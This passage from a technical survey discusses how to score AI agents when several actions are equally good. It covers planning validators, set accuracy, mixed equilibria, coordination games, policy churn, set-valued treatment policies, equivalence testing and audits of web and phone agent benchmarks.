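The inferred values are a weak point. The values inferred after reasoning predicted only 45.2% of new moves, compared with 25% for guessing. Ties limit how high this figure can go, because when an agent chooses at random between two equally good moves, even perfect values can predict its choice only half the time. This makes it hard to tell how bad the inferred values are.

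Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at 98,310 points and made it choose a move. The move it preferred was optimal 76.7% of the time. Its preference changed six times on average before it settled, and some of those changes may have been between two optimal moves.

### Plans that a program can check

A formal planning problem lists the facts that hold at the start, the goal facts that must hold at the end, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold just before it and the goal holds at the end. A program called a validator checks this by going through the plan action by action. It does so without a reference plan,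 so it accepts any valid plan.

The number of equally good plans grows quickly as a problem gets larger. In Gripper, a standard planning problem, a robot with two grippers carries balls from one room to another. Moving two balls takes five actions: two pickups, a move and two drops. The robot can choose which ball to take first, which gripper to use for it and which ball to drop first, so there are eight shortest plans. With four balls, there are 384 shortest plans, each with 11 actions.

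*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) used the validator VAL to check language models' plans for 50 tasks described in plain English. It also checked whether each plan was as short as possible. A breadth-first search found the optimal length $L^*$ by examining every situation one action from the start, then every situation two actions away, and so on until it reached the goal. A valid plan of length $L$ scores $L^*/L$, and an invalid one scores zero. The grader needs only $L^*$ for each task, which is much easier to obtain than a list of all the optimal plans. However, an extra action lowers the score more on shorter tasks, to 0.80 when the optimal plan has four actions and to 0.98 when it has 63.

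Of the plans that worked, 83% had the optimal length. The main problem was impossible actions, which appeared in 89% of the failed plans. The best of the four models, GPT-4o, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance. These models are old, and the newer Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% on four sets of problems from PlanBench, another planning benchmark, according to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025).

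Ten of the 50 tasks have no solution, so all the actions in them tie at zero. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues broke this tie by letting the models declare a task unsolvable and counting only that as correct for these ten. The models did so in 32 of 360 attempts at the unsolvable tasks. They declared a solvable task unsolvable once in 1,440 attempts.

In a second version of the test, the models carried out their plans one action at a time and could ask to check the current state before acting. An impossible action ended the attempt. The limit on requests was high enough to allow a check before every action. A perfect agent would gain nothing from checking, because it could work out the state from the task description. Since action value assumes optimal behaviour afterwards, checking first and acting at once have the same value. The two choices were not equal for these models. They checked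 before only 7.3% of their actions, and impossible actions ended 84% of their failed attempts at solvable tasks. The best success rate fell to 40%. Set accuracy would penalise the impossible action, but not the decision to skip the check before it.

### One good action or the whole set

A failed plan doesn't show which skill the agent lacked. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) splits planning into seven smaller tasks, partly because whole plans are hard to judge when many of them reach the goal. A program used formal models of 13 kinds of planning problem to generate yes/no and multiple-choice questions, such as whether an action is possible in a given state. Each question has one provably correct answer, but random guessing would get about half of the yes/no questions right.

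Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, removed the answer options and added an eighth task, in which the model must name an action that brings the goal closer. Several actions may do so. The benchmark stores actions known to be right, which include the first steps of many optimal plans, and others known to be wrong. If an answer is on neither list, the grader applies the action and has a planning program compute the optimal cost from the new state. Writing $h^*(s)$ for the optimal cost from state $s$, and $t$ for the state after the action, the answer is correct if

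$$h^*(s) - h^*(t) = 1.$$

If the goal is five actions away, any action that leaves it four actions away gets full credit. This is set accuracy, and it can be computed without a full list of the optimal actions.

On this task, o1-preview scored 80%, GPT OSS 120B 78% and GPT-4o 55%, while two models with 8 billion parameters, Granite 3.1 and Llama 3.1, scored 22% and 25%. Accuracy usually fell as the goal got further away, but in two kinds of problem, running a ferry and pointing satellites, one model did better at some longer distances. Kokel and colleagues found that a random action is rarely right in those problems, so the improvement probably didn't come from extra ties making guessing easier.

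In another task from the same benchmark, the model must list every action that is possible in the current state, and it gets credit only for the exact set. GPT OSS 120B, which named a good next action 78% of the time, scored 0% on this task, possibly in part because the length of its answers was limited. The best model, o1-preview, scored 44%, or 57% with partial credit for overlap. A language model that grades agents would need to know the whole set, although an agent that chooses only one action can do well without it.

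More recent models have improved unevenly. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ACPBench Hard on open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-27B found the first impossible action in a plan 93.1% of the time, compared with 26% for o1-preview. But it listed all the possible actions 39.2% of the time, and it correctly named an action that would never become possible, or answered that there was none, 6.9% of the time. Their statistical analysis separates the ability to check single steps from the ability to survey everything that can be reached. Larger models were better at the first but hardly any better at the second, and naming a good next action seems to draw on both.

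Huang and colleagues also show that accuracy depends heavily on the form of the question. With step-by-step reasoning, models scored 2.8% on the never-possible task when they had to produce an answer, 69% when they chose from four options and 63% when they answered yes/no questions. Guessing explains part of the difference. Corrected for chance, so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the four-option score is 0.59 and the yes/no score is 0.26.

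### Deciding where to look

The value of an action can also depend on how many actions are left. *Choosing What to Observe* tests this with a form where one field identifies which of two price tables applies. The agent sees a blurred overview and can open a few regions at full resolution. The answer is yes or no, and each table is equally likely to give either answer.

With two looks, the agent should open the field first and then the table it points to, which gives the right answer every time. With one look, opening the field leaves the agent guessing, with 50% accuracy. Opening either table raises accuracy to 75%, because the table applies half the time and the agent guesses otherwise. The two tables are equally good, so the audit accepts either.

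Five open-weight models each faced 40 pairs of such decisions, and the two decisions in each pair differed only in the number of looks. None of the models made the correct switch from field to table. Choosing at random among the five regions would produce this switch in about three of the 40 pairs, so the models were following a fixed habit rather than guessing poorly. Three of the five models nearly always opened the field first. GPT-5 mini, given an image of the form and a map of its regions, switched correctly in all 48 of its pairs.

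The audit also computes regret at each look, measured in percentage points of expected accuracy. In a longer task with three looks, three of the models lost less than one point on the first look but 22 to 27 points on the other two. In one variant, every first look is equally good, so every model has 100% set accuracy on that look, but the models still lost about 14 points later.

Near-ties had the opposite effect, making small mistakes look large. In 96 decisions where the best options were close in value, GPT-4.1 chose an optimal one 48 times. When given the exact action values, it did so all 96 times. Its set accuracy rose by 50 percentage points, but its average regret fell by only about half a point.

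### When equal actions must be mixed

In all these tests, an agent could always choose the same optimal action without doing worse, but this isn't true when an opponent can learn to predict that choice.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who plays each option a third of the time, all three options are worth 0 on average, so a player who always chooses rock has a set accuracy of 100% and no regret. But an opponent who notices will play paper and win every round.

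If both players choose each option a third of the time, neither can gain by changing alone. This is a mixed equilibrium. The actions a player mixes in an equilibrium must all be equally good, since otherwise the player would do better to drop the worse ones. Yet the equilibrium holds only if the player uses them in the right proportions. If a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $p_R$, $p_P$ and $p_S$, the most an informed opponent can win per round is

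$$\max(p_R - p_S,\; p_S - p_P,\; p_P - p_R).$$

This is the player's exploitability. It is 0 for an even mix, 0.25 for a player who chooses rock half the time and the others a quarter each, and 1 for a player who always chooses the same option. The grader has to estimate the frequencies given what the opponent has already seen, because a player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors uses each a third of the time overall but loses every round once the opponent spots the cycle.

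Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, scored nearly 1.2 million decisions by three language models of 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played five small games with hidden information, including two forms of poker and Liar's Dice. The reference for each game was a near-perfect equilibrium computed by an algorithm.

One of their scores measures whether a model acts on its own beliefs. The model states how likely it thinks each hidden card or position is, and the grader works out which actions would be best if those probabilities were correct, accepting any action within a millionth of the best value. A random action meets this standard 50% of the time in the simplest poker game but only 12% of the time in Liar's Dice. Overall, the models chose such an action 39% to 53% of the time, against a chance level of about 37%, so the lowest result is close to chance even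 though it might look like modest skill on its own.

Their score for randomisation compares the regret of each action against the equilibrium with that of a player who moves at random. Over all games, opponents and settings, the models did clearly better than the random player in 100 of 180 comparisons and clearly worse in 39. The score measures whether the models avoid bad actions, but not whether they mix good ones properly, because a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors has no regret against an equilibrium opponent.

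Measuring the distance from the equilibrium's probabilities has the opposite fault. As Kingston and colleagues acknowledge, it penalises actions that are equally valuable. In Kuhn poker, the simplest of their games, each player gets one card from a jack, a queen and a king. In equilibrium, the first player may bet with the jack at any rate from zero to one third, provided they bet with the king three times as often. One equilibrium therefore never bets with the king and another always does, so the two differ as much as possible at that decision even though both are optimal. But a player can't combine them freely. If someone always bets with the king and never with the jack, a bet reveals the king, and an opponent with the queen can fold every time. Exploitability handles both problems because the grader computes it for the whole strategy.

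Temperature can also determine whether a language model mixes its actions at all. At temperature 0, a model always gives its most probable reply, so one that assigns 34% to rock and 33% each to paper and scissors will play rock every time. Kingston and colleagues found 16 of 46 combinations of model, game and opponent in which the action at temperature 0 never varied with what the model saw. At temperature 0.2, there were five. An evaluator who sees constant play should therefore retest at a different temperature before calling that play a preference.

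### When partners must break ties alike

Predictability helps in a cooperative game. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If both choose the same lever, they get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1, and the tenth has a reward of 0.9.

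An agent that trains with a copy of itself will settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 every time. All nine are equally good for such a pair, so training picks one by chance. When two agents that trained separately in this way play together, they choose the same lever one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Each played perfectly with its own partner, and the two are equally skilled.

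Two strangers do better by choosing the lever that pays 0.9. The nine better levers differ only in their labels, but there is only one lever that pays less, so both players can find it without an agreement. Hu and colleagues used this idea in a training method called other-play, which randomly swaps the labels of interchangeable options for one of the partners. An agent that always chooses the third lever then earns 0.11 on average, while one that chooses the 0.9 lever still earns 0.9, so the agent learns to choose the 0.9 lever.

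The answer changes again if the players share a convention. Two agents that both choose the first good lever in the list will earn 1 every time, as long as they see the same list. Position bias, which would be a flaw in most tests, earns more in this game than carefully choosing the safe lever. Two copies of the same language model might coordinate this way without understanding the problem, and fail as soon as one of them sees the levers in a different order. To measure coordination, an evaluator therefore has to pair the agent with partners it did not train with, shuffle the labels separately for each player, and average the rewards.

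## When action values have to be estimated

Outside small grids and games, an evaluator usually has to estimate action values from a limited number of trial runs. Noise in those estimates makes equally good actions look unequal. If two actions each succeed 80% of the time and the evaluator tries each 100 times, their success counts will differ about 93% of the time.

Noise also creates false ties. With one run per action, two actions tie whenever both succeed or both fail. Actions with different success rates can therefore tie more often than actions with the same rate. Two actions with success rates of 90% and 80% tie 74% of the time, while two actions that each have a rate of 80% tie 68% of the time.

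### Action gaps and policy churn

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many such programs estimate the value of every action and take the one with the highest estimate, called the greedy action. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best, and it is zero when they tie. The smaller the gap, the more easily an estimation error can change which action the program takes.

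*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating earns one point, but half the time it also sends the agent to a bad state permanently, and the expected loss from this slightly exceeds the point gained. Eating once and abstaining afterwards is worth −ε, where ε is a small positive number, and always abstaining is worth 0. The action gap is the difference, ε, and an error of that size can make the agent eat at every opportunity. It then loses ε/(1 − γ/2) in total, where γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.99, the loss is about twice the gap.

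Bellemare and colleagues changed the learning rule so that an action's value assumes the agent will repeat that action whenever it returns to the same state. This widens the gap between the best action's value and the others' without making any bad action optimal. They tested the change on a simulated bicycle that the program steers 100 times a second towards a goal one kilometre away. A successful ride typically takes 50,000 steps or more, so a single decision hardly affects the result and most decisions are probably near-ties, but a rider that keeps getting them slightly wrong never reaches the goal. Early in training, the standard rule produced riders that circled the goal forever, while the changed rule soon produced successful rides.

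The greedy action can also keep changing during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured the share of states in which each update changed it. In DQN, a widely used program that learns Atari video games, a single update changed the greedy action in about 10% of states, which amounts to a million changes per state over 10 million updates. When the researchers informally asked more than 50 specialists how many updates a 10% change would take, the median guess was 1,000. Even late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update changed about 5% of greedy actions.

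These programs use one neural network to compute the values for every state, so an update based on a small batch of experience also shifts the values of states outside the batch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how the resulting changes in values and in policy cause further changes in each other. Schaul and colleagues attribute churn mainly to the combination of a shared non-linear network and noisy updates. They found that it dropped sharply when only a linear part of the network kept learning.

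Such noise can change the greedy action only where the best actions have nearly equal values. The clearest evidence comes from Catch, a simple game with a paddle and a falling ball, for which the researchers could compute exact values. Long after the program had learned to play perfectly, its greedy action still changed, mostly in states where the best actions tied exactly, typically while the ball was still high up. Changes in states where the choice mattered became rarer and rarer.

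The Atari evidence is mixed on whether near-ties cause churn. A training method that widens action gaps reduced churn substantially, as expected if they do. But when Schaul and colleagues gave a program three copies of every action, most changes were not between copies. In Pong, where every action either moves the paddle up, moves it down or leaves it still, the changes didn't follow those groupings either. The researchers conclude that most changes are not between equivalent actions.

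That test mainly detects actions that are equivalent throughout a game. Two moves can also tie only in some states, such as when the ball is far away, and a count over the whole game would not reveal this. The steady scores suggest that many of the changes were harmless. But without exact action values for the Atari games, we can't tell what share of the churn was between actions with nearly equal values.

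Because of churn, two snapshots of a program taken a few training updates apart may perform equally well but break many ties differently. An evaluator should therefore compare several snapshots and several training runs before attributing a tie-breaking pattern to the training method rather than to when training stopped.

Small gaps also increase the amount of data a program needs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022) studies programs that learn from a fixed record of past decisions. It guarantees a near-optimal policy if each state has a unique best action, but the data required grows with the inverse square of the action gap, so halving the gap quadruples the data needed. The guarantee does not apply when actions tie exactly for best.

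### How small losses add up

An evaluator who can't identify exact ties might accept every action whose value is within ε of the best. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, show how much an agent can lose under this rule. It loses at most ε on the first step, at most γε on the second after discounting, and so on:

$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \cdots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

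If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the total loss can reach 1, a hundred times the maximum loss on any one step. To keep the total below 0.01, the evaluator would have to accept only actions within 0.0001 of the best.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the agent loses the full ε at every step forever. The agent that always eats cake loses only about 2ε with the same discount factor, because it soon reaches the bad state, where it can make no further mistakes.

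### Recommending a set of actions

A set-valued policy recommends one or more actions in each situation and lets a person choose among them. Fard and Pineau (2011) introduced the idea as "non-deterministic policies". They looked for the policy that allows as many actions as possible while keeping even the worst sequence of allowed choices close to optimal. Their method needs a complete model of the environment, and its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Tang and colleagues developed a version that learns from experience, so that doctors could choose among treatments with similar expected outcomes.

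The simplest rule, accepting every action whose ordinary action value is high enough, fails because action values assume that the agent acts optimally afterwards. Suppose an agent is one step from a goal worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the rule accepts any action worth at least 80% as much as the best one. Stepping back, returning and then entering the goal is worth 0.81, so the rule accepts the step back. An agent following this rule could step back every time, never reach the goal, and so earn nothing.

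Tang and colleagues' "near-greedy" rule instead assumes that every later choice will be the worst one the policy allows. Write $\pi(s)$ for the recommended set in state $s$ and $\zeta$ for the fraction of the optimal value $V^*(s)$ that the user is willing to lose. The rule is

$$\pi(s) = \{a : Q^\pi(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)V^*(s)\},$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ and then making the worst allowed choices. A program can learn such a policy in two stages:

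1. It estimates the optimal values with a standard method.
2. It keeps acting, and after each step it finds the actions in the new state that currently meet the threshold. It then moves its estimate for the action it just took towards the reward plus the discounted value of the worst of these. If no action meets the threshold, it uses the best one.

In the example with the goal, the near-greedy rule has no solution. If the policy leaves out the step back, that step is worth 0.81 and meets the threshold. If the policy includes it, the step is worth 0 in the worst case and fails the threshold.

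Tang and colleagues prove that the rule has exactly one solution if no state can recur and no reward is negative. The proof works backwards from the end. Suppose that from every later state, even the worst allowed choices keep at least a fraction $1-\zeta$ of the optimal value. An optimal action $a^*$ with immediate reward $r$ then satisfies

$$Q^\pi(s,a^*) \ge r + \gamma(1-\zeta)\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] \ge (1-\zeta)V^*(s),$$

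where $s'$ is the next state. The second inequality holds because $r$ is not negative. The optimal action therefore always qualifies, so the set is never empty, and the rule itself excludes anything worse than the limit.

The researchers first tried the method in simulations. In one, the agent moved along a chain of five positions, and the four actions at each position differed only in small rewards. With a tolerance of 5%, the policy allowed 2.75 actions per position on average and kept 95.2% of the optimal value in the worst case. Fard and Pineau's method found sets of the same average size at that tolerance, and slightly larger ones at 3% and 4%. In a version of the chain where the agent could move backwards, the near-greedy method did not converge on a policy at tolerances from 20% up to, but not including, 100%.

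They then applied the method to the records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. The program sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states and, every four hours, chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was 100 points for survival and -100 for death. With a tolerance of 5%, the policy recommended more than one treatment in half the states, and it offered more alternatives in states with a better outlook.

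On records not used in training, one statistical method estimated the value of the best single policy at 91.6 and that of the set-valued policy at 84.3, a loss of about 8%. Another method estimated 92.2 and 89.7, a loss of about 3%. Neither comparison tests the worst-case limit directly, because both methods assume that doctors spread their choices over the recommended set. The guarantee also doesn't cover this problem, because death has a negative reward.

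In some states, the program rated very high doses of both fluids and drugs as nearly equivalent to no treatment, which looks suspicious. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that doing everything or nothing led to a similar outcome. The near-tie could also be noise, because a treatment had to appear only five times in a state's training data to be available there.

*Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) addresses errors in the model itself. Its method limits the total loss under every plausible forecast of a patient's blood pressure and cholesterol, whichever recommended treatments the doctor and patient choose over time. The researchers tested it on patient models representing about 32 million adults with high blood pressure and more than one admissible treatment. With a limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about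 11 days in full health, the method certified alternative treatments for 93.6% of these adults. When the researchers ignored forecast uncertainty, the sets of treatments they constructed met the limit for only 0.2%, because a set that is near-optimal under one forecast may not be near-optimal under another.

A set can also be large because there is little data. The method in *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) recommends several treatments when their outcomes are statistically indistinguishable, so the size of the set reflects how ambiguous the evidence is. A doctor can use such a set whatever the reason for its size, but someone studying how doctors break ties needs to know whether the treatments are equally good or there is too little data to tell them apart.

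### Agreement when every action fails

Failures can make very poor actions look reliably best, as they did for Luna in the recovery experiment of Xu and colleagues. Luna was one of three GPT-5.6 models in that experiment, and each model tried every recovery action eight times on every task, for a total of 864 episodes. The researchers used four of the eight attempts to select the best actions and the other four to check the selection. When they compared one attempt per action from each half, the two sets of best actions matched as follows:

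| Model | Sets of best actions matched | Selected actions later succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 85.4% | 1.4% |
| Terra | 77.6% | 4.5% |
| Sol | 73.4% | 8.3% |

The model with the most agreement had the least success, because an occasional success breaks the tie among failures and makes the sets match less often. In 487 episodes, the model broke the rules of the recovery procedure and scored zero without reaching the final test. Many of the ties therefore reflect the models' trouble with the procedure and give little evidence about which recovery action is better.

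Agreement can also fall while success stays the same. On a set of 24 planning tasks, Terra's agreement fell from 40.4% with one attempt per action to 8.3% with four, while its success rate stayed at about 76%. The extra attempts broke ties but did not lead to better selections. Counting near-ties as ties did not reliably raise agreement. With a tolerance of 5% of the score range, agreement rose to 25% on these tasks but fell from 16.7% to 12.5% on another 24.

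Xu and colleagues prove that a record of which action was ahead can never reveal how well the actions work. Suppose action 1 succeeds 90% of the time and action 2 succeeds 80% of the time. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Now define a second pair of actions by swapping the two and turning every success into a failure and every failure into a success:

$$Y_1' = 1 - Y_2, \qquad Y_2' = 1 - Y_1.$$

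The new actions succeed 20% and 10% of the time. But $Y_1' - Y_2' = Y_1 - Y_2$ in every round, so action 1 leads, trails or ties in the same rounds in both cases. No method that uses only this record can distinguish a pair of good actions from a pair of bad ones. The average success rate of the two actions is enough to distinguish them, and an evaluator who has run the trials can already compute it.

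They also prove that no procedure can reliably certify an exact tie from a finite number of runs. Suppose a procedure may announce a false tie at most 5% of the time, whatever the true success rates are. This limit applies when the rates are 80% and 80.0001%, because they are not tied. If both rates were exactly 80%, the results of any fixed number of runs would look almost the same, and the closer the two unequal rates are, the smaller the difference in results becomes. The procedure therefore announces a tie at most 5% of the time even when the tie is real.

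A standard bound on sampling error can certify a unique winner if its lead is large enough. In the researchers' simulations, the bound certified the winner 97.9% of the time with 128 runs per action and a lead of 40 percentage points, but less than 0.1% of the time with a lead of six points, even with 512 runs.

### Finding a winner and showing equivalence

Two actions aren't necessarily equally good just because a test finds no significant difference between them. Suppose one action succeeds in 16 of 20 runs and another in 14 of 20. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the first action's success rate minus the second's runs from about −17 to +37 percentage points. These results are compatible with a tie or with a large advantage for either action.

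To show equivalence, an evaluator has to choose a margin, the largest difference that is too small to matter. A common method is two one-sided tests. With a margin of five points, one test checks whether the data rule out action A being worse than action B by five points or more, and the other checks whether they rule out A being better by that much. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the evaluator can call the actions equivalent within the margin. This avoids Xu and colleagues' impossibility result because a tiny change in the success rates no longer turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

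If both actions really succeed with probability $p$ and the margin is $\delta$, the number of runs per action needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is about

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The number 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test, and 1.282 comes from letting each of the two tests fail 10% of the time, or 20% in total. With a success rate of 80% and a margin of five points, the formula gives about 1,100 runs per action.

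The evaluator can then declare equivalence if the observed success rates differ by less than about 2.2 points. If the true difference is two points, the actions are still equivalent by the chosen standard, but the chance of declaring them equivalent falls to about 54%.

Finding a good enough winner is cheaper. Here the evaluator can set an indifference zone, a range of differences within which either choice is acceptable. The number of runs only has to be large enough to pick the better action, say, 95% of the time when its lead is at least as large as the zone. If the lead is smaller, a wrong pick costs little. For two actions that succeed about 80% of the time, the approximate numbers of runs per action are:

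| Margin or indifference zone | Finding a winner | Showing equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 90 | 270 |
| 5 points | 350 | 1,100 |
| 2 points | 2,200 | 6,900 |
| 1 point | 8,700 | 27,400 |

A search for the best program for each game, like that of Stephenson and colleagues, only has to identify a winner. Grading competence usually requires no more than that, since an agent that picks either of two actions with close values has little regret. A study of preferences has to establish that the actions are about equally good, which takes more work. If an agent picks one action 70% of the time and that action is four points better, the pattern may show only that the agent noticed the difference.

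Two actions can each be equivalent to a third without being equivalent to each other. If the margin is five points and A is worth four points more than B, which is worth four more than C, then A and B are within the margin, as are B and C, but A and C are eight points apart. An evaluator should therefore test every pair before calling the whole set tied. The margin also has to suit the number of decisions, because a loss that is acceptable once may be unacceptable if repeated a hundred times.

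### When the best treatment is not unique

Ties also complicate estimates of how well the best option works. Suppose two treatments each cure 80% of patients, and researchers try each on 100 people. Each observed cure rate has a standard error of four points. If the researchers report the higher rate, they will overstate the true value by about 2.3 points on average, because they pick whichever treatment happened to do better. If one treatment is far better than the other, chance rarely affects the choice and this bias nearly disappears.

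A larger study reduces the bias at a tie, but the standard error shrinks at the same rate, so the bias remains about 0.56 standard errors. A confidence statement that ignores this bias can therefore be invalid however large the study is. For example, if ten treatments are equally good and researchers calculate a 95% lower limit in the usual way for the one with the highest observed cure rate, the limit will be above the true rate about 40% of the time, instead of 5%.

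Statisticians call such a problem irregular. The value of the best treatment is the maximum of several averages, and the effect of errors in those averages on the maximum changes abruptly when the best treatments tie. A correction that works for a tie is too large when one treatment is clearly ahead. The researchers can't simply check which case they are in, because no finite study can establish an exact tie.

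The problem is common when doctors choose treatments according to patients' characteristics. If a treatment makes no difference to some group of patients, the best treatment for that group is not unique, and the estimated best rule may change from one sample to the next. In *Statistical Inference for the Mean Outcome Under a Possibly Non-Unique Optimal Treatment Strategy*, Luedtke and van der Laan (2016) developed a method that goes through the patients in order, estimating a rule from earlier patients and evaluating it on later ones, so that no patient's outcome influences the rule evaluated on that patient. Its confidence intervals can be valid even if the best rule is not unique.

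A simpler precaution is to choose an action using half the data and estimate its value using the other half. Xu and colleagues did this with their recovery attempts, so luck in the selection did not inflate the 1.4% success rate. If several actions are tied for best, it doesn't matter which one the researchers select, because they all have the same value.

### Avoiding the worst action

An evaluator who can't tell which of several good actions is best may still be able to identify a clearly bad one. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried scoring an agent by how often it picks the worst action. They saved the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 points where a language-model agent had to choose between up to four options: ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. They ran each available option for one turn, let the agent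 finish the task, and scored the result for success, cost and serious errors.

They ran each option only once, so the scores were noisy. When they repeated the whole process, for three sets of runs in total, the best option changed at 345 of 725 shared decision points, so an answer key that recorded one best action would have been unreliable at about half of them. At 12.6% of decision points, the choice made no difference to the score.

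The researchers had trained a separate program, a controller, to choose among the four options for the agent. They scored it at decision points that had at least three options and a single worst one. Lower is better:

| Tasks | Random choice | Trained controller | Always look something up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in development | 31% | 14% | 10% |
| New | 31% | 9% | 5% |

This score doesn't penalise an agent for how it chooses among several good options, and small errors in their estimated values don't affect it. But it sets a low standard. On new tasks, the controller avoided the worst option far more often than chance, yet its choices were worth no more on average than always taking the best fixed option. Always looking something up, which requires no judgement about the situation, scored even better. Each "worst" label also came from a single run, so some of these labels are probably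 wrong too.

The score also measures one decision at a time. When the controller made every decision in the development tasks, the agent's overall task score fell by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose by 0.03 when the controller handed control back to the agent after proposing the same option three times in a row.

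## Audits of benchmarks for language-model agents

Tests of software agents rarely use action values. The grader usually compares the agent's steps with a recorded solution or checks its final output. Audits of these tests have found that graders fail some correct work and pass some incorrect work, and that a grader that avoids one of these errors often makes the other.

### Recorded clicks and tool calls

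Mind2Web is a dataset of tasks on real websites, with a recording of the clicks and typing that a person used to complete each one. The agent sees one recorded page at a time and predicts the next action. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) still uses the dataset and counts a step as correct if the agent picks a recorded target and the operation matches, including any text. The test then moves to the next recorded page, whatever the agent did.

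Phone-control datasets also record only one action at each step, even when several would be correct. In *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) give the example of booking a flight, where the agent could tap the search button, type the destination into the search bar or open a shortcut for exploring trips. To measure the effect, they took 508 tasks in 66 apps from existing datasets and had two language models propose other good actions for each screen. A team of 27 annotators then corrected the lists, and each list was settled by a majority vote of three people. The average screen had 2.95 valid actions. Accepting only the recorded action lowered agents' scores by up to 16 percentage points, or about half in relative terms.

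Im and colleagues also estimate that a dataset with one recorded route has up to a 66% chance of penalising a valid action. This figure is 1 − 1/2.95, which assumes that every screen has the average number of valid actions and that agents choose among them at random. Because the number of valid actions varies from screen to screen, the average of its reciprocal is higher than 1/2.95, as explained earlier, so even an agent choosing at random would be penalised less than 66% of the time. Real agents probably also favour the same obvious buttons as the people who made the recordings, which would lower the rate further.

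Comparisons of tool calls can be even stricter. Ragas' *Agentic or Tool use*, the manual of a toolkit for testing language-model applications, describes a score that equals the accuracy of the arguments if the calls come in the reference order and zero if they don't. If a user asks for the weather in Paris and London, and the reference lists Paris first, an agent that looks up London first scores zero by default. It gets full marks if the evaluator chooses the flexible-order setting.

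### Recorded tests compared with live ones

Agents often do better on live websites and apps than on recordings. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) mentions an agent whose success rate was 12% on recordings and 36% live, and calls the recorded score a lower bound on the true one. *UItron* (2025) reports that the same model consistently scored higher live than offline on popular Chinese phone apps. Ties explain only part of such gaps, because a live agent can also go back after opening the wrong menu, whereas one wrong step in a recorded test fails the whole task. The MobiBench comparison is better evidence about ties because the agents face the same screens under both scoring methods.

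Recorded tests would still rank agents correctly if every agent lost the same number of points. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared six models' step accuracy on recordings with their success in AndroidWorld, a benchmark that runs agents on live phone apps. The two rankings differed, with a rank correlation of 0.66. Two unrelated rankings of six models would agree at least that well about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the recorded score predicts live success.

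*OpenCUA* (2025) found a clear positive relationship between agents' scores on its own set of 100 recorded computer tasks and their performance in live runs. Its recorded test accepts more than one action at a step, so the result supports tests of that kind more than tests that accept only one. The live runs were also limited to 15 steps, which left agents little room to recover from mistakes.

Live tests can also overstate agents' competence. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a live version of Mind2Web with 300 tasks on 136 websites and had people judge the results. Success rates were far below those that developers had reported on WebVoyager, an earlier live benchmark, and many recent agents did no better than a simple one from early 2024.

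### Lists of acceptable actions

MobiBench keeps the recorded screens but accepts several actions on each, and it agreed with human evaluators 94.7% of the time. The test always follows the original recording, so if the agent opens the shortcut for exploring trips, it still sees the screen that follows the recorded action, and the test rewrites its history as if it had taken that action. Choosing a valid action on every screen is not always the same as following a correct path, although Im and colleagues argue that it effectively is. An agent could keep switching between good routes and never finish any of them, like the chess networks that kept changing their winning plans. The high agreement with human evaluators suggests that such cases are rare in these tasks.

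*ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, does not rewrite the agent's history of actions. Several people record the same task, and a program merges matching screens into a map of routes. The agent passes if its actions lead to the final screen and it declares that it has finished. If two recordings share one screen in the middle, the map contains four routes, including two that nobody recorded. Merging lets the grader accept more good behaviour, but two screens can look alike even when, for example, the agent has entered a travel date on only one of the routes. The grader also accepts clicks up to 50 pixels from the recorded one, which could include a neighbouring button on a crowded screen.

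The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of whether models can turn requests into tool calls, lists acceptable values for each argument. One task asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 units and a height of 5. The call must give both numbers but can include or omit the unit. Such lists work well for numbers and short names, but an email or a search query has too many good answers to list. So for tasks that run over several turns of conversation, the leaderboard also checks the state of a simulated system.

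### Checks of the final state

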